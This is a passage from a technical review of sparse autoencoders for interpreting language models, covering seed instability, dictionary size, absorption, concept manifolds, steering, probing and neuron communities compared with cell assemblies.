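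The last row of the table matters most for the analogy. The units in the 1996 model stood for neurons in V1, so evidence about how many V1 neurons are active at once was directly relevant to the model. An SAE's coefficients belong to a separate network that the researcher adds, so the language model's own units may all be active for every input even if the SAE describes their joint activity with 36 atoms. Doubts about sparseness in the visual cortex therefore don't count against SAEs, and good results from SAEs don't show that a language model codes sparsely in the way Olshausen and Field proposed for the brain.

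### What researchers use SAEs for now

SAEs have led to a family of related tools, two of which Barez and colleagues cover in detail. Transcoders predict an MLP layer's output from its input using a few active features, and crosscoders share features across several layers. Researchers use these two tools to trace circuits, the paths by which some features in a model activate others.

Researchers can also use SAEs to measure superposition, as Bereska et al. (2025) do in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* by estimating how many features a network effectively represents. Elhage and colleagues had found preliminary evidence that superposition makes networks easier to fool with slightly altered inputs. But Bereska et al. found that training a network to resist such inputs sometimes increased the number of features it represented, which counts against superposition as the cause of this vulnerability.

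Researchers have also brought the method back to neuroscience. A common way to measure how similar two systems are is to predict one's activity from the other's. If two networks represent the same features but combine them differently in their units, they will look less similar than they are. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026) replaced the units' outputs with SAE coefficients before making such comparisons. Similarity scores typically rose, both between artificial vision networks and between those networks and brains.

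### Why sparse coding might recover a network's features

Most of these uses depend on the atoms corresponding to features that the network represents. Klindt and colleagues argue that they should, and a later version of their argument appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026). They assume that hidden features, such as the presence of an elephant, produce the data, and that one could in principle work back from the data to the features. They then use two premises to reach a conclusion about recovering the features.

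The first premise is that the network represents the features linearly, so that its activation vector is *y* = Φ*z*, where *z* lists the features' strengths and each column of Φ is one feature's direction. A theorem about networks trained to classify inputs supports this premise. It assumes that the data arise in a particular way, that training reaches the best possible solution, and that the layer has exactly as many dimensions as there are features. The last condition is a serious problem for the argument because superposition means having more features than dimensions, so the theorem covers only networks that don't need sparse coding to separate their features. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch.

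They also offer direct evidence that a vision network represents objects in pictures approximately linearly. They added the network's activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum resembled the vector for a picture of both. Ten more examples gave a similar result, while adding the pictures' pixels did not. Some features can't be fully linear, however. The angle of a rotating object returns to its starting value after 360°, so a single direction can't represent it.

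Summing feature directions can also lose information about which properties belong together. A scene with a red circle and a blue square contains the same four properties (red, blue, round and square) as a scene with a red square and a blue circle. If the activation vector were only the sum of the directions for those properties, it would be the same for both scenes. A network that can tell the scenes apart must represent something more, perhaps features for combinations such as "red circle".

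The second premise is that features are sparse, with at most *K* of the *N* features active at once. Klindt and colleagues assume this because any one image contains only a few of all possible objects. Whether this holds depends on the world and on which features one counts. It is less plausible for properties that nearly every input has, such as the brightness of an image or the position of a word in a sentence.

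Given both premises, compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about reconstructing signals from few measurements, shows that recovery is possible with high probability if the number of dimensions *M* satisfies

$$M > C\,K\log\frac{N}{K}$$

for some constant *C*. The features' directions must also preserve the differences between sparse combinations reasonably well. In the example with three features, activating all three gives the same zero vector as activating none, so no method could tell these cases apart. For the GPT-2 dictionary, with *K* at 36 and *N* at 16,896, *K* log(*N*/*K*) is about 221, comfortably below the 768 dimensions available. But this leaves out the constant, and both *K* and *N* describe the SAE. Nobody knows how many features GPT-2 has or how many are active at once, so the calculation can't show that the condition holds.

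Compressed sensing also assumes that Φ is known. With a language model, the researcher has to learn the directions and the coefficients together. In theory, this can recover the features under suitable conditions, though not their order or scale. In practice, the search can get stuck in a solution that no small change improves, and the SAE's encoder adds error through its amortisation gap. Klindt and colleagues suggest that these difficulties may explain why SAEs don't always find the same features in different models.

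Nobody has a list of the true features to compare with the result, so the last step in their procedure is to test whether people can make sense of the atoms. This assumes that a true feature is easier to understand than a mixture of several. The tests also depend on context. The odd one out in "apple, orange, android" is "android" if the subject is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. The assumption is also questionable, because a network could use a feature that no person has a name for. An atom that is easy to interpret would then not necessarily be one the network uses.

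## Whether sparse dictionaries find the network's own parts

Many researchers hoped that SAEs would produce interpretable atoms and, with enough of them, list everything a model represents. Someone could then check, for example, that the model never lies. This assumes that the atoms are the network's own parts, which can be tested. If they are, training the SAE again should return the same atoms, and an untrained network shouldn't yield equally good ones. An atom should also be active whenever its property is present, and changing the atom should change what the model does.

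### Different seeds give different atoms

An SAE's weights start as random numbers generated from a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in the seed. Both had 32,768 atoms and learned from the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the atoms of the two dictionaries to maximize the average similarity of the pairs, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

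Only 42 per cent of the atoms were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 atoms on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. The threshold for a match, a cosine of 0.7, isn't especially strict, since it allows an angle of up to 46° between two atoms. Paulo and Belrose also compared nine SAEs on the Pythia layer and found that about 35 per cent of a typical dictionary's atoms had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, so a single training run misses atoms that a researcher might want.

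Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each was a TopK SAE with 16,384 atoms, which kept only the 64 largest coefficients for each token. For every atom in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a similar atom, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 75 per cent. This is higher than the figure of 42 per cent partly because they compared only the decoder directions, and the model and layer also differed. About 52 per cent of the atoms were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

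Removing unstable atoms did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable atoms for every stable one. They used this ratio to make the comparison fair, because unstable atoms were active for 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones. The automatically written explanations of unstable atoms mostly concerned fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, while those of stable atoms more often concerned phrases and broader meanings.

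The unstable atoms of different SAEs also occupied much the same region of activation space. Suppose, for example, that all directions in a plane are equally common in the data and that an SAE has three atoms for that plane. Atoms at 0°, 120° and 240° then describe the data exactly as well as atoms at 60°, 180° and 300°. The nearest atoms in the two sets are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match, although both sets cover the same plane. The matching test can also count atoms as matches when their exact directions are arbitrary. If each seed rotated the three atoms by a random angle, they would match about three times in four.

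Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on artificial data with 32 dimensions, in which 80 features had independent directions and 20 shared a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but atoms for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The researchers don't claim that this mechanism explains every unstable atom in a real model.

The seed's effect also depends on the SAE's design. The table gives results for GPT-2 at similar sparsity. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each atom.

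| Design | Active atoms per token | Variance explained | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The original ReLU design is the most stable but reconstructs the activation vectors least accurately. Its stability helps to explain the more optimistic findings in earlier work. For example, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to the seed, though it compared only two seeds.

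Defenders can reply that better training reduces the problem. Longer training of the TopK SAEs lowered the unstable share, but only to about 8 per cent, where it levelled off. Gerasimov and colleagues got better results by collecting the atoms that recurred across several SAEs and using them to start a new dictionary. After brief training, it reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

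A dictionary that is the same with every random seed might still not contain the network's own parts. Principal components analysis gives the same components every time, yet most of its components for photographs did not resemble any known receptive field. Reappearing with a new seed is therefore only a minimal test for an atom, although one that fails it is a poor candidate for a part of the network.

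### Larger dictionaries contain different kinds of atom

The researcher also has to choose the number of atoms. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further). They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 atoms, and also used two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

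One test of completeness inserted atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A better reconstruction meant the smaller SAE had lacked that information, and a worse one meant it already had the information, which was now counted twice. Atoms with no close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. For instance, the SAE with 1,536 atoms had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing similar.

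What happens to the atoms as dictionaries grow is a bigger problem for SAEs than this result, since nobody would expect 768 atoms to cover all of language. Some broad atoms split into narrower ones. For example, an atom for base64-encoded text became separate atoms for digits, letters and encoded characters. Other atoms merge to represent combinations. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six atoms can represent each colour and each shape, and needs two active atoms for a blue square. A dictionary of nine can have an atom for every combination and needs only one active atom, but this sparser code hides the separate colours and shapes, as the sparser code did in the three-atom example.

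Leask and colleagues looked for such merging by training a second SAE on the atoms of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 atoms and described each of the original 49,152 atoms with about four of its own. It broke the atom for Albert Einstein into atoms for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the explanations of an original atom's pieces picked that atom from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance.

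This is good evidence that atoms in large dictionaries resemble combinations of simpler atoms, but weaker evidence about how GPT-2 itself represents things. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the atoms' directions. Even a perfect decomposition wouldn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from those pieces, since a model that has learned facts specific to Einstein might well use a direction just for him.

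Leask and colleagues think SAEs can still be useful and recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as one useful way to divide activation space. Both positions are reasonable, but accepting either one means giving up the claim that there is one correct list of atoms and that SAEs find it.

### What SAEs find in untrained networks

Researchers often judge atoms by automated interpretability scores. A language model reads passages where an atom is active and writes an explanation of what activates it. The same model or another then uses the explanation to predict where the atom is active in other passages, and the score measures how often the predictions are right.

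Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several versions of each model with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. They also used the models' weights from before training.

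For 100 atoms sampled from each SAE, the scores for random and trained networks were often similar, especially in the larger models. Reconstruction measures were also similar in many cases. Scores fell to near chance only in a control condition, where the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector for each token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

The control suggests that random networks score well because their activations keep some of the sparse structure of the text. A network with random weights still turns the same word into related vectors each time, and most words are rare. An atom that is active for a single word is easy to explain, whether or not the network was trained. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may be describing a random network correctly, since the network only passes on the structure of its input.

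Trained networks did differ from random ones in their later layers, where atoms were active for a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract features. Atoms from random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed test on a random GPT-2, the stable atoms nearly disappeared, although explanations of individual atoms could still score well. So SAEs do pick up something that training puts into a network, but a high interpretability score isn't evidence that they have done so.

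Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, studied SAEs for three vision networks on three sets of images. They adapted the automated score to images and checked it in a study with human participants. Standard measures of SAE quality, including reconstruction accuracy, sparsity and the overlap between atoms, didn't correlate with this score or with one another. Improving an SAE on one of these measures therefore doesn't necessarily make its atoms easier to understand.

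### Absorption

In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues described a failure they called feature absorption. An SAE might have one atom that seems to represent words starting with L and another for the word "lion". The first atom may then stay inactive for "lion", so anyone using it to find words starting with L would miss that word without warning.

The sparsity penalty is enough to cause this. Suppose a network represents "starts with L" and "lion" by two perpendicular vectors of length 1. It represents the word "lamp" by the first vector alone and the word "lion" by the sum of the two. Both dictionaries in the table reconstruct these vectors perfectly with two atoms.

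| Atoms | Coefficients for "lamp" | Coefficients for "lion" | Penalty for "lion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with L" and "lion" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| "starts with L" and the sum of both directions, scaled to length 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The dictionary that matches the network has the higher penalty. Merging required an additional atom in the three-atom example but requires none here, so keeping the dictionary small does not prevent merging.

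Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a general condition that every optimal dictionary must meet. With two atoms at an angle *θ*, it works out as follows. Take all the inputs for which atom 1 is inactive, and calculate

$$\frac{a_2 - \bar{a}_2}{\bar{a}_2}$$

for each, where $a_2$ is atom 2's coefficient and $\bar{a}_2$ is its average over all inputs. (This assumes that atom 2 is sometimes inactive.) The value of −cos *θ* must lie within the range of these numbers, and the same must hold with the atoms exchanged.

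The dictionary that matches the network fails this test. Its atoms are at right angles, so −cos *θ* is 0. Whenever "starts with L" is inactive, "lion" is inactive too, so the fraction is always −1 and the range doesn't include 0. The other dictionary passes. Its atoms have a cosine of 0.71, so −cos *θ* is −0.71. When "starts with L" is inactive, the word may be "lion" or something like "tree", so the fraction runs from −1 to a positive number, which includes −0.71. Exchanging the atoms also gives a range that includes −0.71.

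So no atom in an optimal dictionary is active only when another one is. Even if a network represented both the general category and the particular case every time, an optimal sparse dictionary would not show it. Dorrell therefore argues that the splitting of broad atoms in large dictionaries is not evidence that networks lack hierarchies. The theory describes ideal sparse coding and leaves out the limits of an SAE's encoder, but real SAEs met the conditions on the kind of data used to train them. They met the conditions less well the more the test data differed from the training data, so an atom may not represent the same thing in unfamiliar text as it does in training text.

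Several researchers have tried to solve the problem with a different architecture. *From Flat to Hierarchical* uses a matching pursuit encoder, whose repeated subtraction lets a general atom and a specific one be active together. The design suits networks in which directions for concepts at different levels of a hierarchy are at right angles, as in the "lion" example. In networks that process both images and text, it found features common to the two that standard SAEs had missed. This is an improvement for hierarchies of that form, but someone still has to check that the network's hierarchies have it.

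### Concepts that form curves

An atom is a single direction, so an SAE may also divide a concept badly if the network represents it in several dimensions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences in which one thing varied, such as a temperature, an age, a colour or a day of the week. The activation vectors at layer 19 lay along curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds, with similar values close together. The days of the week formed a loop. Moving an activation vector gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly. The smoothness alone is weak evidence, because small changes in a transformer's activations normally produce small changes in its output. The outputs also changed predictably, for example in how the model described temperatures, which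 is stronger evidence.

Suppose the seven days of the week form such a loop, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Three SAE atoms, 120° apart, can reconstruct all seven days, and together they would show that the days lie in one plane. The coefficients for each day add up to between 1 and 2, depending on how close the day is to an atom. With seven atoms, one pointing at each day, each day needs only a single coefficient of 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours separate atoms whenever there are enough of them, and inspecting the Tuesday atom would not reveal the circle.

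Bhalla and colleagues compare the use of many local atoms, which they call "tiling", to population codes in the brain. In practice, they found that SAEs divided some stretches of a curve more finely than necessary and covered others with several redundant atoms. On artificial data with known shapes, a small group of atoms captured each shape best when about four atoms were active per input.

Bhalla and colleagues see this as a defence of the networks and, in part, of SAEs. An SAE that reconstructs well must preserve the curve somewhere in its atoms, even if no single atom reveals it. Curves would also explain why SAEs trained from different seeds learn different atoms, since there are many equally good ways to tile a circle. In artificial data, the researchers could identify the atoms that belonged to the same shape by looking at which tended to be active together and which excluded one another.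 Such a group of atoms is a module in one of the three senses of the word, the one defined by joint use. But many atoms in real SAEs take part in several concepts, and Bhalla and colleagues consider this way of recovering the curves unreliable for now.

### Structure over time

Standard SAEs also treat each token separately. The training objective sums the error and the penalty over tokens, with no term linking one token to the next. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show in *Priors in Time* that this is equivalent to assuming that the active features at one position are independent of those at every other, and that the number of active features follows the same distribution throughout a text.

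Their measurements on two language models contradict both assumptions. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations at a given position, across many texts, rose steadily with position in the text. It stayed nearly constant in artificial signals they had built to have statistics that didn't change over time. Up to 80 per cent of the variance in a token's activation vector lay in the space spanned by the vectors of the preceding 500 tokens. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, for example, 500 random directions would account for only about 12 per cent.

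The independence assumption may do less harm than it seems to. An SAE can still give neighbouring tokens similar coefficients, because each token's activation vector already contains information about its context. A fixed limit on the number of active atoms is a more serious problem. A TopK SAE that keeps 64 atoms at both the fifth token and the five-hundredth may describe the later one less completely.

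Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which first predicts as much of the activation vector as it can from earlier tokens, then applies a sparse code only to the rest. The predictable part followed events in stories and handled "garden path" sentences, which mislead the reader about their grammar until late in the sentence. Standard SAEs did poorly on both.

### Shared word forms

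Researchers need to know how much superposition a network has before they can judge how well a sparse autoencoder removes it, and ambiguous words make this harder to estimate. A unit that responds to the word "bank", whatever its meaning, can seem to represent two unrelated concepts, a lender and the side of a river.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared MLP activations for pairs of sentences whose target words were the same or different and had the same or different meanings. They used 407 ambiguous words from texts in which people had labelled the meanings, and nine models ranging from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In all nine, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. For the largest, Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. Much of what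 looks like superposition in such words may therefore be a response to spelling.

They also argue that the models don't simply inherit this effect from the input token vectors, but their GPT-2 results suggest otherwise. Their index of how much the word form contributes falls from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth in GPT-2's layers, while the token vectors score between 0.71 and 0.88 across the models. This looks like an input signal that fades as the model computes the meaning.

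In SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, between 18 and 36 per cent of the atoms active for ambiguous words responded about equally to two meanings of a word. Quadrupling the size of the GPT-2 dictionary hardly changed that model's share. Ait Hou and Hwa describe these atoms as blending senses, but an atom that responds to nouns would also respond equally to both meanings of "bank". Their main example is active for 232 ambiguous words and on nearly half of all inputs, so it can't be detecting the form of any one word. Responding to something that two meanings share is another way a unit can look polysemantic without superposition.

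### Steering and practical tasks

The most direct reply to all these objections is that changing an atom's activation changes the model's behavior. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its usual maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Researchers have since used SAE atoms to steer other models.

Steering shows that the model's later layers respond to a direction, but it can't show that this direction is one of the network's own units. Suppose the later layers read one direction, and an SAE has an atom with a cosine of 0.7 to it. Adding 10 units of the atom moves the activation vector 7 units along the direction the layers read. An atom from another seed, with a similar cosine to that direction, would steer the model about as well. Bhalla and colleagues add that if a concept forms a curve, a push along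 a single atom soon moves the vector off the curve into a region the model never normally uses, which may explain why steering with individual atoms is often unreliable.

A harder test is whether atoms help with a task more than simpler methods do. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared probes that read an SAE's coefficients with ordinary probes that read the model's activations. It used 113 labelled datasets and tested conditions in which good features should help most, such as few examples or many wrong labels. SAE probes did better on some tasks, but combining them with ordinary probes was not consistently better than combining ordinary probes alone. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simple linear probe recognised harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt better than SAE-based probes did. The team then gave SAE research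 a lower priority.

These results also bear on whether the atoms are the network's own parts. If one atom represented exactly the concept being tested, a probe would only need to find that atom, which should take far fewer examples than learning a weight for every dimension of the activation vector. The lack of a consistent advantage suggests that atoms often don't match the concepts people test for. It is also possible that the atoms are correct and the model has no unit for a concept such as harmful intent.

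Defenders of SAEs answer that probes need labelled examples, so a researcher has to know in advance what to look for, while an SAE can turn up candidates nobody thought of. Bhalla and colleagues mention the use of SAEs to debug deployed models and to find possible biomarkers in a model trained on epigenetic data. For this purpose, the atoms don't have to be unique or complete, as long as someone tests each candidate by another method.

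### What would count against sparse structure in the network

Most of these failures could occur even if a network's activations were made up entirely of sparse features. In the "lion" example, the vectors were sums of two rarely active features, and the best sparse dictionary still got one of them wrong. The failures are therefore a good reason not to treat the atoms of today's SAEs as a network's units, but they are poor evidence about whether the network has some kind of sparse structure. Successful reconstruction is also limited evidence, since SAEs can reconstruct the activations of random networks well too.

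Evidence against sparse structure would have to come from the best available sparse code, not just one type of SAE. The clearest evidence would be that no dictionary of any size, however its coefficients were calculated, could preserve a model's behaviour without activating nearly as many atoms as the layer has dimensions. The SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 activated far fewer, between 35 and 44 atoms per token in a layer with 768 dimensions. The reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the dictionary grew from 768 atoms to 98,304. Replacing the layer's activations with the largest SAE's reconstruction did about 2 per cent as much damage to the model's predictions as replacing them with zeros. But zeros ruin the predictions almost completely, so 2 per cent of that damage may still be a noticeable loss. The remaining error could consist of many rare features that a larger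 dictionary would find, or of something that isn't sparse.

The growth in dimensions that Lubana and colleagues measured is more of a challenge, because a long text might eventually involve too many features at once for a sparse description. Their method still uses a sparse code for what is new at each token. Bhalla and colleagues also assume that only a few concepts are active at a time, but they allow each concept to be a curve or surface that takes a group of atoms to describe.

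## What could count as a cell assembly in a trained network

If a concept can take several atoms to describe, researchers may do better to look for groups than for single atoms. They have found at least four kinds of group in trained networks, and each resembles a cell assembly in a different way.

| Candidate | Members | What makes them a group | Can one member activate another in a single pass? |
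|---|---|---|---|
| Feature direction | units of one layer | they are active for the same inputs | no |
| Neuron community | units of several layers | they influence the same predictions | yes, if the other is in a later layer |
| Co-active features | atoms of an SAE | they are active in the same stretches of text | no |
| Weight cluster | units of several layers | strong weights join them | yes, if the other is in a later layer |

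Signals run only forward during a pass, so none of these groups can have the two-way excitation of Hebb's assembly. Each group can have only some of the properties Hebb described, or must produce them by other means.

### Groups of units within one layer

A feature direction in an MLP layer is a list of numbers, one per unit, so one can also read it as a group of units that take part to different degrees. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, search for such groups directly. They record a layer's activation vectors for many tokens as the columns of a matrix *A*, and look for two smaller matrices with

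$$A \approx ZY$$

Each column of *Z* represents a group, and its entries give each unit's contribution to that group. Each column of *Y* contains the nonnegative coefficients used to add up the groups for one token. The program also sets all but the largest entries in each column of *Z* to zero, which limits how many units make up a group, or "atom" in sparse coding. This differs from the limit in sparse coding, which is on how many atoms describe an input.

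With 100 groups per layer in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, more than three quarters of the groups matched sentences about their concept better than neutral sentences. The groups also steered the models' output better than large published SAEs. The method has been tried with only a few hundred groups per layer. Another language model scored the steering, although its scores agreed well with human scores on a sample of 50.

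In GPT-2, the groups for the seven days of the week shared a core of units, and each group also had units of its own. Amplifying the core raised the model's scores for all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying Monday's own units raised the score for "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the scores for the other six names. Of the 42 effects that one day's own units had on another day's name, 40 were negative. This resembles the inhibition between assemblies that Wagner-Carena and colleagues found in mouse visual cortex, but here the units suppress competing words in the output and can't suppress one another, because they are in the same layer.

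Feucht and colleagues found another group of this kind in 2026. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 28 units in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that carry out addition in base 10. The model uses them for sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The units fall into sets that respond to numbers with different periods. For example, one unit might separate odd from even numbers, and another might follow the last digit. The group does a recognisable job and the model reuses it, but its members can't excite one another within a pass, so it is closer to a population code than to a cell assembly.

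### Features that are active together

One can also group an SAE's atoms by when they are active. Yuxiao Li, Max Tegmark and colleagues did this in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), using an SAE with about 16,000 atoms for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They divided text into blocks of 256 tokens and clustered atoms that were active in the same blocks more often than chance would predict. Atoms in the same cluster also tended to point in similar directions, far more than they would by chance. Atoms for code and mathematics formed one such cluster, which the researchers called a "lobe" by analogy with the brain.

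However, a block of 256 tokens is long enough that two atoms can be active in the same block without ever being active on the same token. An atom for semicolons and one for function names, for example, may both be active in every block of program code only because of the subject of the text. Outside sources like this also make co-firing weak evidence in brains. The atoms also depend on the SAE's random seed and size, so a different SAE might give different members.

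### Units clustered by their weights

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Filan and colleagues grouped units by their weights, not their activity. They treated a trained network as a graph, with units as nodes and the absolute values of the weights as edge strengths, and divided it so that as little weight as possible ran between groups. Their measure, the normalised cut, adds up the share of each group's connection weight that leaves the group. For two equal groups, it is about 1 if connections are spread evenly and 0.4 if only a fifth of each group's weight leaves. Trained image classifiers were usually easier to divide than networks before training, and often easier than copies with the trained weights shuffled within each layer.

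In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Shlomi Hod, Filan and others tested whether the clusters have specific functions by ablating them and examining what their units responded to. Clusters found from the weights alone were often more important to the network's accuracy, and more consistent in their responses, than random groups of units. Zhengyan Zhang and colleagues applied a similar idea to transformers in 2022. They grouped the units of each MLP layer by their weights or by which units were active together, and ran only some of the groups for each input. The models kept over 95 per cent of their performance on various tasks while using 10 to 30 per cent of the MLP weights.

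These results are more encouraging than those of Béna and Goodman, whose networks could have modular wiring but little specialisation. However, weight clusters are flawed candidates for assemblies because the clustering uses absolute values, which treats a weight of −3 the same as a weight of 3. A cluster may therefore consist of units that inhibit one another, the opposite of what Hebb proposed.

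### How to find a neuron community

Shilov and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, start from the model's predictions. For each of about ten million pieces of text, they let Llama 3.1 8B predict the next token and score every MLP unit by

$$\left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h}\right|$$

where *h* is the unit's output at the last token and *p* is the probability of the token the model thinks most likely. The derivative is the rate at which log *p* changes with the unit's output, so the product estimates the change if that output fell to zero. With an output of 2 and a slope of 0.3, the score is 0.6, and removing the unit should cut *p* to about 55 per cent of its value. The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant, which it rarely does exactly. As a check, Shilov and colleagues looked for the addition units that Feucht and colleagues had found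 by a slower method. The 40 highest-scoring units in the layer included 17 of 28 for sums and 14 of 15 for weekdays.

The program keeps the five highest-scoring units in each of the first 30 layers and counts how often each pair appears together. Raw counts would favour units that are influential everywhere, so it converts each count to a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds chance. For example, if one unit is among the top five in 500 of 10,000 prompts and another in 400, they should coincide by chance in 500 × 400 / 10,000 = 20 prompts. If they coincide in 60, a common approximation divides the excess of 40 by the square root of 20 and gives a z-score of about 9. Two units that each appear in 2,000 prompts should coincide 400 times by chance, so 440 coincidences give a z-score of only 2, despite the much larger count.

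A pair of units gets an edge in the graph only if it has a z-score of at least 8 and at least five coincidences. The second requirement is there because a single coincidence can produce a high z-score for rare units. If two units each appear in only 10 of the 10,000 prompts, one coincidence gives a z-score of nearly 10.

Next, the Leiden algorithm divides the graph into groups. It searches for the division with the highest value of

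$$\sum_{c}\left(e_c-\gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2}\right)$$

where $e_c$ is the total of the z-scores inside group *c*, $n_c$ is the number of its members, and γ is a price for every pair that the group contains. Take two sets of three units, with z-scores of 300 within each set and 100 between them. At γ = 64 the best division puts all six together, at 256 it keeps the two sets apart, and at 512 every unit is on its own. (Scores in the hundreds are realistic, since the proportions that gave 9 in 10,000 prompts give about 280 in ten million.) No single price suits every mechanism, so Shilov and colleagues use six values from 32 to 1,024 and pool the results. They keep groups of up to 128 units, and remove 17 "always on" units that are among the most influential for more than a fifth of all prompts.

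### Three causal tests

So far the members of a community have only appeared together. To find out whether they matter, Shilov and colleagues set units to zero on a further ten million prompts and measure how much the prediction changes. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D=\sum_{w}p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

where *p*(*w*) is the probability of next token *w* in the intact model and *q*(*w*) is its probability after the change. If the model was certain of a word, a divergence of 0.2 means that the word's probability has fallen to 82 per cent, and 0.7 means that it has fallen to about half. A community has to pass three tests on the same prompt and in the same layers.

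1. **Necessity.** Zeroing the community's units must give a divergence of at least 0.7.
2. **Sufficiency.** Zeroing all the other MLP units in those layers, apart from the always-on ones, must give a divergence of at most 0.2.
3. **Layer necessity.** Zeroing the community as well must again give at least 0.7.

The third test excludes prompts for which the tested layers hardly matter, since almost any group would then seem sufficient. All the attention layers and the MLP units of every other layer stay intact, so a "sufficient" community may not be able to make the prediction by itself.

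One community of six units, each in a different layer between layer 2 and layer 14, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel sound after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", chosen regardless of whether the community had passed on those prompts. Zeroing the six units gave a median divergence of 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the model's most likely next word changed from "essential" to "crucial". Zeroing six random units changed very little. When they kept those six units and four always-on units, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 MLP units in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

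Zeroing all the MLP units in the six layers except the always-on ones gave a median of 3.15, less damage than zeroing the six units alone. Presumably some of the other units promote words that fit the sentence but not the article, and the community normally outweighs them.

Other communities close brackets, complete phrases such as "each other", copy a name from earlier in the text, or detect plural endings. One community, which has 42 units, takes part in multiplication and division, including converting kilometres to miles. A language model sorted 5,281 communities into classes, and the largest class, fixed phrases, contained 42 per cent of them. Grammar accounted for 3 per cent of communities but 15 per cent of the prompts that the classified communities explained, since a few grammatical choices recur in nearly all text. The model's labels may be wrong, but the causal tests don't depend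 on them.

### How much the communities explain

Shilov and colleagues found a community that passed all three tests in at least one layer for 10.3 per cent of the held-out prompts. For 8.7 per cent, a single community passed in at least four layers, and for 3.3 per cent in at least twelve. With a limit of 16 units instead of 128, a community still passed in at least one layer for 6.7 per cent.

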